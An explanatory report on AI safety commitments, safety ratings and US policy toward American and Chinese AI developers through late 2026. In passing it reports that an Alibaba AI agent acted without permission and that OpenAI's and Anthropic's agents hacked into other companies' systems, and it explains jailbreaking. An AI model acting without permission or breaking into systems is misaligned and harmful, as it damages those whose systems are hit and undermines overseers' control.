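# How seriously the US government, US AI companies and Chinese AI developers take AI safety, and whether market pressure weakens company commitments

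## The actors, the risks and the two questions

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing harm, whether by accident, through deliberate misuse, or because a system acts in ways its makers can no longer control. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable general-purpose systems. Much of what they do about severe risks depends on their own promises. They made these promises partly because governments urged them to, and while competing with firms that may not have promised the same.

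### Governments and developers

The US federal government affects AI safety by making laws, buying AI as a large customer and convening talks with industry. It does not compete as a developer, and it gets its money from taxes and borrowing rather than from selling AI models.

Five companies lead AI development in the United States. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, depend on investors and on customers who pay for access. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 after an $81 billion offering, the largest on record according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026). OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027. Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. Advertising funds most of what Alphabet and Meta do, so neither needs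 its models to cover their costs soon. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok, now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX, which raised about $75 billion when it listed in June 2026.

The five companies differ on open weights. A model's weights are the numerical parameters it learns in training, and a developer who publishes them for download can no longer control or withdraw the model. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models. OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some smaller models but keep their strongest ones closed, and xAI has released older versions of Grok. Meta was for years the main American advocate of open weights, with its Llama models, but has since begun to keep flagship models closed.

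Among the Chinese developers, DeepSeek is the best known abroad. It grew out of a quantitative hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, set up with two classmates. Liang still held 67.4% of the company after a funding round in November 2026 that implied a value of US$86 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). That is about a seventeenth of the $1.5 trillion valuation at which Anthropic sold its shares. Alibaba and Tencent are large internet companies that pay for their models, Qwen and Hunyuan, out of their other businesses. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and Z.ai, known until 2025 as Zhipu, began as start-ups backed by larger companies. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, calls Moonshot "Alibaba-sponsored", and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, lists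 Alibaba companies, Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi among Zhipu's backers. All five developers have published open weights, and most have usually released their models this way, though Alibaba has kept some of its largest models closed.

In both countries, some of these companies own shares in their rivals, which complicates the competition between them. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) lists Tencent among the investors in DeepSeek's latest funding round, along with the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom. The Chinese state is therefore an indirect shareholder in a company that it also regulates. Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic in selling AI models or services, both bought Anthropic shares in a private placement alongside its listing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued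 at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

### Thresholds and promises to stop

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached so far. That level keeps rising, so the frontier models of 2023 no longer qualify. Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from a highly capable model, mainly through cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of human control.

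Developers set out how they intend to handle this risk in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The main part of the policy is the threshold, the capability level at which stronger safeguards or a halt are meant to apply. Suppose a company sets its biological threshold at a model that can guide someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a known pathogen. Before release, specialists give the new model a series of laboratory-planning problems. If it does so well that they cannot rule out this kind of help, the company must install filters that detect and block such requests. It must also guard the model's weights more closely, because a thief could run the model without the filters. If the model does badly, the company does not have to take either step.

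Suppose the filters turn out to be easy to trick. If the company had made a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or releasing a model if adequate safeguards are not ready, it would have to hold the model back even if customers were waiting. A competitor clause is a term in a safety framework that lets a company relax a safeguard, or keep going, because of what its rivals do. With such a clause, the company might release the model anyway, arguing that a rival was already selling an equally dangerous one and that its own restraint would protect nobody. The timing of the decision matters even more for a developer of open weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. The developer has to decide before publication and cannot reverse the decision afterwards.

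### Two senses of safety

Content safety has a different aim, which is to prevent a model from producing illegal, offensive or politically forbidden output. A model can be good at this and bad at containing frontier risk, or the reverse. For example, a chatbot that refuses to discuss a banned political subject may still help an attacker break into a power company's network. The two aims do not divide neatly by country. American companies also practise content safety, and their early promises to the White House covered discrimination and the labelling of AI-generated images as well as biological weapons.

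The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, roughly freedom from unintended harm, and security, or protection against an attacker. This makes the distinction harder to see in Chinese texts, and translators have to choose between the two. The title of one draft national standard contains *anquan* twice. In its translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University rendered the word once as part of "cybersecurity" and once as "safety". When Chinese research institutes issued a set of company commitments in July 2025, they used *anquan* once in the Chinese title and wrote "Security and Safety" in the English one (bilingual text on the Chinese site Secrss, 2025).

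The same phrase can therefore refer to different aims. CSET's translators observe that the draft standard deals with some cybersecurity concerns but is mainly meant to stop AI systems from generating content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography and defamation to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. Another Chinese standard that CSET translated lists more than 30 safety risks. Some are widely recognised outside China, such as algorithmic bias and the disclosure of personal information, but the standard also includes guidelines particular to China on how a model should answer questions about the country's political system. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls key parts of the Chinese state's view "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". That judgement about political freedom may well be right, but it leaves open how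 carefully a Chinese developer checks whether its model could help someone build a weapon. A company's *anquan* team may filter speech, protect its servers or test for dangerous capabilities, and one has to look at the team's work to know which.

### What the companies promised

Most of the standards used here come from three sets of voluntary promises. The oldest dates from 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to a list of commitments at President Joe Biden's White House. According to the text, archived by AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised to test their systems before release, including for biological and cyber risks and in part through independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased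 weights from theft, make it easy for outsiders to report flaws, develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and publish accounts of their systems' capabilities and limits. The list did not require any company to set a threshold or to stop. The promises were non-binding and, according to JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI* (2023), covered only generative models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed later. xAI is on neither of the 2023 lists.

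The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, are much more demanding. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it chose them, and set out a procedure for when a model reaches one. In the extreme, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below the threshold. This is a full pause commitment, since it covers development as well as release. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is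 low enough to continue. It may withhold details from the public if disclosing them would increase the risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information, and it may change its approach as the science develops if it publicly explains why.

Sixteen companies signed at Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, xAI and Zhipu. They included all five leading American developers and one Chinese company, Zhipu. Singer reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and he doubts that lack of interest explains their absence. MLex reports that more companies joined in February 2025, including Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic and the Chinese developer 01.AI.

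In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese consortium under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, issued a set of safety commitments with seventeen first signatories, which did not include Moonshot. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists several of them under registered names that few foreigners would recognise. "DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, "Volcano Engine" belongs to ByteDance, "Xiyu" is MiniMax and "Zero One Everything" is 01.AI. The others are Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary, Fourth Paradigm, Huawei, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime, Tencent, Zhipu and the security firm 360.

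These companies promised to appoint a leader and a team responsible for AI *anquan*, to have specialists attack their models before release to find weaknesses, to protect training data and infrastructure, to be open about what their models can and cannot do, and to study new hazards, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents. One clause calls for suitable safety measures in open-source projects, which the Seoul text does not specifically address. Singer thinks the Chinese drafters modelled their text on Seoul's because the wording is so close in places, and he reads the two documents as a sign of convergence. That seems fair for testing and transparency, but the texts differ on holding back models. The nearest thing to a threshold in the Chinese document is a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but it does not commit companies to hold back a model that exceeds them.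 Singer's explanation is that Beijing wanted AI to lift the economy and did not want to look restrictive. According to Secrss, the July 2025 version added the prevention of frontier risks and more international cooperation. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) treats this addition as marginal.

Voluntary commitments also work differently in China, where a company that signs one may be agreeing early to what a ministry will later require. Singer notes that an earlier pledge from the same alliance, in 2019 and 2020, laid the groundwork for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

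For the ten developers introduced above, the record of first signatures looks like this:

| Developer | White House, 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Chinese industry, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google (for Google DeepMind) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | No | No | Yes |
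| Tencent | No | No | Yes |
| Moonshot | No | No | No |
| Z.ai (as Zhipu) | No | Yes | Yes |

### The two questions

How seriously do the US government, US AI companies and Chinese AI developers take safety, judging by their rules, their daily practice and the sacrifices they make for it, as well as by what they say? And will commercial competition weaken companies' safety commitments over the long run?

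Documents, test results and conduct around a single date can partly answer the question about present attitudes. The question about competition is harder because a promise is easy to make but becomes hard to keep later, when a model is ready, the safeguards are not, and a rival is about to release. The claim that market pressure weakens commitments is about what happens at such moments. Market pressure here means the pull of customers, investors and rivals towards faster release and lower cost. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview that the Council on Foreign Relations published in September 2026, Connor Martin compares the position of Anthropic and OpenAI to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down alone without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. He adds that the market's likely reaction gives companies a strong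 incentive to keep going even if they sincerely believe they should slow down. Companies may still act against these incentives.

Judging whether market pressure weakens a commitment requires comparing successive versions of the same promise in a company's policy and checking what happened shortly before it changed. The cause may still be unclear. A company may rewrite a threshold because a rival has pulled ahead or because its scientists have found a better test, and the Seoul text expressly allows revision for the second reason. A promise may also have gone unchanged for years only because no model has come near the threshold. The record is also short, since the oldest of these promises dates from July 2023 and Anthropic had been publicly traded for barely two weeks at the start of December 2026.

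## How to measure whether an organisation takes safety seriously

Outsiders have to judge how much a company's managers care about safety by what the company says and does. Some of that evidence is easy to produce even if the managers don't care at all. The main kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, are public statements, written commitments, observed practice and costly restraint.

### Four kinds of evidence

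Public statements are the weakest evidence because they don't commit an organisation to anything. A chief executive who warns a conference about catastrophic AI may even benefit the company by advertising how powerful its models are. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match what their companies did commercially or said about legislation. Elon Musk, for instance, personally supported a Californian AI safety bill, SB 1047, while xAI stayed largely silent on policy. A dismissive statement is often better evidence than a concerned one, because it does not impress cautious customers or officials. The same reviewers say that leaders of the French developer Mistral consistently play down frontier risk, and Mistral has published no safety framework.

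A written commitment gives outsiders something to check, but the wording may be loose and the company can rewrite it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, examined 12 frameworks. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development. Rewriting can also hide a problem from anyone who reads only the latest version. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded them, and in August it published a final framework that no longer contained them.

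Observed practice includes the tests a company runs, the way it treats employees who raise concerns, and how its models behave when outsiders attack them. It is stronger evidence than a promise because it shows whether the company did the work. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), written by independent experts, says companies' implementation of their frameworks "can be mixed". However, companies largely choose which practices outsiders see. A developer may test thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish a long report on the tests that went well. Openness can also count against a company. OpenAI was the only developer in the July 2026 index to explain how its external testing related to its internal use of a model, and it disclosed that the testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The reviewers criticised this, but they had no such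 detail to criticise at companies that disclosed nothing on the subject.

The hardest evidence to fake is restraint for safety's sake that loses an organisation money, time or competitive position. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. But restraint can have other motives. A refusal may please employees and other customers, and a company may blame safety for a delay when it is short of computing power or its model is not good enough to sell. To judge how much safety mattered, outsiders would have to compare the company's decision with what it would have done without safety concerns, which they can usually only estimate. A lack of restraint may only mean that a developer's models were weaker, because a developer well behind the frontier may never have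 had a model that it had reason to withhold.

The same kinds of evidence can help readers judge a government. Its statements are speeches and strategies, its commitments are laws and orders, and its practice is what its agencies test and enforce. A government might show restraint by giving up a military use of AI or accepting slower growth in a favoured industry. The ratings described below cover only companies.

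### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, a US-based non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies, has published four editions of its index since late 2024. The July 2026 edition was still the latest it listed at the start of December. That edition covers the five leading American developers, Mistral, and three Chinese developers: Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud division. It does not cover Moonshot or Tencent. The institute chose companies based on their continued investment in frontier models and their models' standing on Arena, a public leaderboard, on 11 April 2026. It also chose them to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

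The index has 37 indicators, which the institute sorts into six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers the tests a company has actually run on its flagship model, such as whether it looked for hacking ability, measured in controlled experiments how far the model helps people do harm, and let outside experts test it before release.
- Current harms (9) covers scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, along with privacy, resistance to tampering, known incidents and military use.
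- Safety frameworks (4) covers how well a company's published policy identifies, measures and reduces risks, and who is responsible for carrying it out.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, and how it treats whistleblowers.
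- Information sharing (10) covers openness about how models should behave, participation in voluntary schemes, incident reporting and lobbying.

The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026. On 20 April they also sent each company a survey of 35 questions about topics companies rarely disclose, such as their whistleblowing rules and their ties to outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

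Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each expert gave letter grades in the domains they knew, judging the companies against a fixed standard instead of against one another, and decided how much each indicator within a domain should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and took the average for each domain. For example, a B (3.0), a C+ (2.3) and a C (2.0) from three reviewers would average 2.43, which is a C+. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so a domain with four indicators counts as much as one with ten.

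| Developer | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Score, December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | -0.01 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | -0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | -0.07 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 | -0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 | -0.11 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | -0.52 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | -0.55 |
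| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | n/a |

The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Small changes between the two editions mean little because both the panel and the indicators changed. Two of the eight winter panel members left before the summer and one new member joined, and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points, which put it just below the 2.3 boundary, though one passage of the July report still lists it as a C+. The falls of more than half a point at xAI and DeepSeek are harder to attribute to a change of panel.

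An overall score can also stay steady while the grades behind it change. Anthropic's grade for risk assessment fell from B to C+, but its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-, even though reviewers in the same edition complained that the company had weakened its pause commitment. They considered its framework the most detailed of the nine and evidently gave that detail more weight than the weakened commitment.

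### How the ranking changes with the domain

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the top three places in every domain, sometimes sharing them. Below them, the order depends heavily on what one chooses to measure:

| Domain | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | F | F | D- | F |
| Current harms | D- | C- | C- | F | D- |
| Safety frameworks | C- | D- | D- | D | F |
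| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D+ | F | D- | F | F |
| Information sharing | D+ | D | D | D | D- |

A reader who cares mainly about present harm would put Z.ai and Alibaba well ahead of Meta and xAI. The reviewers marked Meta down for its record on children's safety, which led to a $375 million jury finding, and for incidents involving sexual companion chatbots. They marked xAI down over reports that people used Grok to make sexual images of children and to "nudify" photographs. Alibaba's models did better on benchmarks than the reviewers expected. One of its AI agents acted without permission, but they thought the company handled the incident properly.

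The companies rank differently on governance. Meta gets a D+, while Z.ai gets an F because it has not published a clear governance structure or a channel for whistleblowers. The reviewers disagreed about how to treat such gaps. Some found "not much to evaluate" at Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies. Alibaba, which had a documented case of retaliation against a whistleblower, received a D-. Z.ai's F therefore reflects missing information more than known misconduct.

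Z.ai's lead over Meta on current harms is far too small to offset its deficit across the other domains. By a rough calculation from the published grades, current harms would have to count about four times as much as each other domain for Z.ai to match Meta's overall score. The US and Chinese companies' scores do overlap, though. xAI scores below two of the three Chinese developers, and Meta's score is closer to Z.ai's than to Google DeepMind's.

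Many of the benchmarks in the "current harms" category measure whether a model refuses harmful requests and behaves honestly. Some of that is content safety, which Chinese developers have strong reasons to work on. The "risk assessment" category relates much more closely to frontier risk, and all three Chinese developers get an F in it because the reviewers found little or nothing to assess.

### How far to trust the index

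The Future of Life Institute campaigns for restrictions on AI development. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reports that the institute enlisted public figures as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon to sign a statement opposing work that could lead to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Its president, Max Tegmark, also wants companies to have to convince experts that a model is safe before selling it. The institute openly presents the index as a way to put reputational pressure on companies.

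This most obviously affects the grading of information sharing, where companies can gain credit on two of the ten indicators by cooperating with the institute, on one by answering its survey and on the other by endorsing the superintelligence statement. If reviewers gave all ten indicators equal weight, these two together could change a company's overall score by at most 0.14 points. That is enough to reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba, which are 0.01 points apart, but much less than the 1.34-point gap between Anthropic and Meta.

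The reviewers' own views could matter more. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, quoted on the Future of Life Institute's web page for the index, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous", and another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. A panel less worried about AI risk might well have given higher grades, but it would be less likely to change the order of the companies. If someone who thinks existential safety is a distraction dropped that domain, then, going by the published scores, every company would keep its place, except that Z.ai and Alibaba might swap.

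The reward for disclosure is a bigger problem. The five companies that answered the survey all rank above the four that did not. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more to credit. Meta, the only American company that did not answer the winter survey, answered the next one and its score rose. xAI, which had always answered before, did not answer that one and its score fell. Both companies changed in other ways too, so it is impossible to say how much the survey affected either score. Answering did little for Z.ai, which finished only just ahead of the non-respondent Alibaba.

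The institute acknowledges most of these limits. It cannot verify what companies tell it, so it has to assume that their official reports are true. It cannot assess how well they protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. It also concedes that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture, the habits by which staff and managers notice danger, report it and let it override other goals. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) tells business buyers that the grades do not certify any particular model as safe to use. The evidence stops on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect anything companies did later.

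The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave failing grades to DeepSeek and Z.ai, but the institute cautioned that it had scored companies on self-governance and information-sharing, norms "far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture". It added that Chinese companies had less need to make their own rules because China already regulated advanced AI. The institute tried to correct for this in the 2026 edition by giving reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese laws and standards for each domain. It admits that a fair comparison is still difficult, because nobody knows whether an American company is more likely to keep a voluntary promise than a Chinese company is to follow a draft standard.

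The warning applies most strongly to governance, where a published whistleblowing policy is an American and European expectation. It is a weaker excuse for low grades in risk assessment, because testing whether a model can help with biological weapons has the same purpose in Hangzhou as in San Francisco. Even so, an F in risk assessment means only that a developer has shown outsiders no such test. Mistral, which releases models with open weights, has also objected that the index's framework does not suit its approach to developing them, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That would be a fair complaint about some indicators, but releasing a model openly makes it more important to test it first.

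### What other ratings measure

SaferAI's ratings cover only one of the six domains, but in much more detail. In the December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, and the median of the 12 companies was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 51%. The study includes no Chinese developers because none had published a framework, although Z.ai had promised one at Seoul.

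These scores measure what companies put in writing. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind because its framework described its risk modelling and monitoring more firmly. But AI Lab Watch, a separate rating that also looks at practice, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, which came third with 24%. The study predates the framework that Anthropic adopted in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

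Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) rates how much companies disclose about building and deploying their models. In the December 2025 edition of its *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 13 companies averaged 41 out of 100, down 17 points in a year, although several indicators had also become stricter. IBM came first with 95, but its score is weak evidence about frontier risk because IBM does not compete at the frontier. A post on the programmers' site DEV Community, *Do know about the AI transparency index?*, gives scores of 32 for DeepSeek and 26 for Alibaba. Both companies release open weights, but weights alone do not reveal what data went into a model or how the developer tested it.

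Willingness to answer questions also depends on who is asking. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Google, OpenAI and Meta among the companies that submitted their own reports. Anthropic answers the Future of Life Institute's survey but did not submit a report to Stanford, so the Stanford team compiled one for it, as it did for xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and much less on industry-wide incentives. If that is right, competition does not push every company equally towards secrecy.

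The index and the SaferAI study both find that Anthropic and OpenAI lead, that even the leaders fall well short of a good standard, and that thresholds are too vague and independent oversight too weak. All 12 companies in the SaferAI study scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the index uses SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain and draws on SaferAI's evidence. The Stanford ratings are more independent, but support only the narrower finding that most developers disclose little.

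### A checklist for new claims

These questions can be put to any new claim about a developer's safety, whether it comes from the company, a critic or a rating.

1. Is the claim about a statement, a commitment, a practice or a costly restraint, and who is the source?
2. Does it concern frontier risk or content safety?
3. If it is a commitment, what exactly must the company do, and when? Look for "may", "as appropriate" and competitor clauses, and compare the text with the previous version.
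4. If it is a practice, has anyone outside the company checked it? Find out who paid them and whether they could publish what they found.
5. If it is restraint, what did the company give up, and would it probably have done the same for other reasons?
6. If it is a rating, which domain produced the result, how old is the evidence, and did the raters treat missing information as failure?

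## What the US government says and does about AI safety

The US federal government can investigate an AI company, refuse to buy from it or stop it serving foreign customers. Since 2023 it has moved from a general requirement that companies report on powerful models, to almost no requirements, to a mixture of voluntary agreements and sudden orders against individual companies. Congress, the government's own testers and the states have often wanted something different from the White House.

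### From a reporting duty to voluntary testing

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the government and hand over the results of its safety tests. Only the largest planned models would reach that scale. Companies did not have to pass the tests or ask permission to release their models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the basis for the reporting requirement.

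Biden's administration had also created the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models by agreement with their developers. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on demonstrable dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on foreign AI systems. Testing remained voluntary, so developers saw little practical difference.

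The AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks but did not require developers to take part. It encouraged open weights, proposed removing regulations that slow the industry, and advised agencies to steer AI funding away from states with burdensome AI laws. The one new condition for developers who wanted federal contracts, that their models be free of "top-down ideological bias", concerned content safety, not frontier risk.

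### The June order, Fable 5 and the Pentagon

In June 2026 Trump signed an order that created the first US framework for classified testing of frontier models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. National security agencies, working with CAISI, use a secret benchmark to measure how well a model finds and exploits software flaws. A model that does well enough counts as a "covered frontier model", and the government encourages its developer to provide access for up to 30 days before release. The benchmark is secret because a published threshold might reveal what American agencies know about attack and defence.

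The order is narrower than Biden's reporting duty because it concentrates on cyberattacks, and legally weaker because a developer may refuse. But it goes further in that officials test the model themselves instead of reading the company's results. Asia Society expects the industry to resist a classified process, and notes that some people see even a voluntary review as a first step toward licensing.

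The Commerce Department acted much more forcefully against a single product, barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It used the Export Administration Regulations, which govern the sale of sensitive technology abroad. Officials worried that foreign adversaries and other groups would "jailbreak" the model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. The department later lifted the order. Biden's reporting duty had given officials no power to take a model away from customers. But an order about one model does not set a standard for how well rival products must resist jailbreaks. Asia Society thinks the order may also have pushed foreign companies and governments to consider Chinese open models, which American officials cannot withdraw.

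Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted that it be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In late February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to do harm. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a parallel supply-chain-risk designation.

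The dispute shows that a developer can lose federal business by keeping a safety limit that officials dislike. It reveals little about how officials regard cyber or biological risk, because the two sides were not arguing about either.

### Testers without authority

CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the government, but it can only make recommendations, not license models or block their release. Asia Society lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI among the companies that let CAISI evaluate their models. CAISI also tests Chinese models.

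In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him. In June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented the new executive order. Burns's removal and the reported halt in publication are the best evidence that the administration undervalues technical testing, or at least cares more about who controls the testers and who sees their results.

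The security agencies have more authority but less experience testing models. The Office of the National Cyber Director helped draft the June order and wants to lead on frontier models, although it mostly defends networks. Asia Society expects the National Security Agency, which both attacks and defends computer systems, to insist on a major role in deciding when companies release models.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, is an exception. Since April 2024, it and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. They also worked with Anthropic to develop classifiers, filters that detect dangerous nuclear questions. This close work on safety was under way well before another part of the government declared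 the company a risk.

### The White House Accord

By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into other companies' systems, and the heads of both companies were calling for slower development. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The accord therefore covers all five leading American developers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

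Each company made four voluntary commitments, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full:

1. Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
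2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who makes the same checks.
4. Appoint an independent committee of the board to oversee the controls and receive the reports.

The accord's emphasis on auditing addresses a gap that SaferAI found in most of the safety frameworks it studied, which lacked internal auditors. But its terms on holding back models are weaker than those of the Seoul commitments, which all six signatories had already accepted. None of the accord's four points sets a threshold or requires a company to stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies are to develop the standards among themselves.

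The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

The accord was given deadlines on 3 December, when administration officials met the signatories. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have held a first meeting of the board committee by then. Outsiders can now check whether the companies meet these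 deadlines, but the accord remains unenforceable, and hiring an auditor will achieve little if the company chooses what the auditor sees.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term refers to AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump established on 4 October, is a task force on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its three vice chairs include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a senior Pentagon official.

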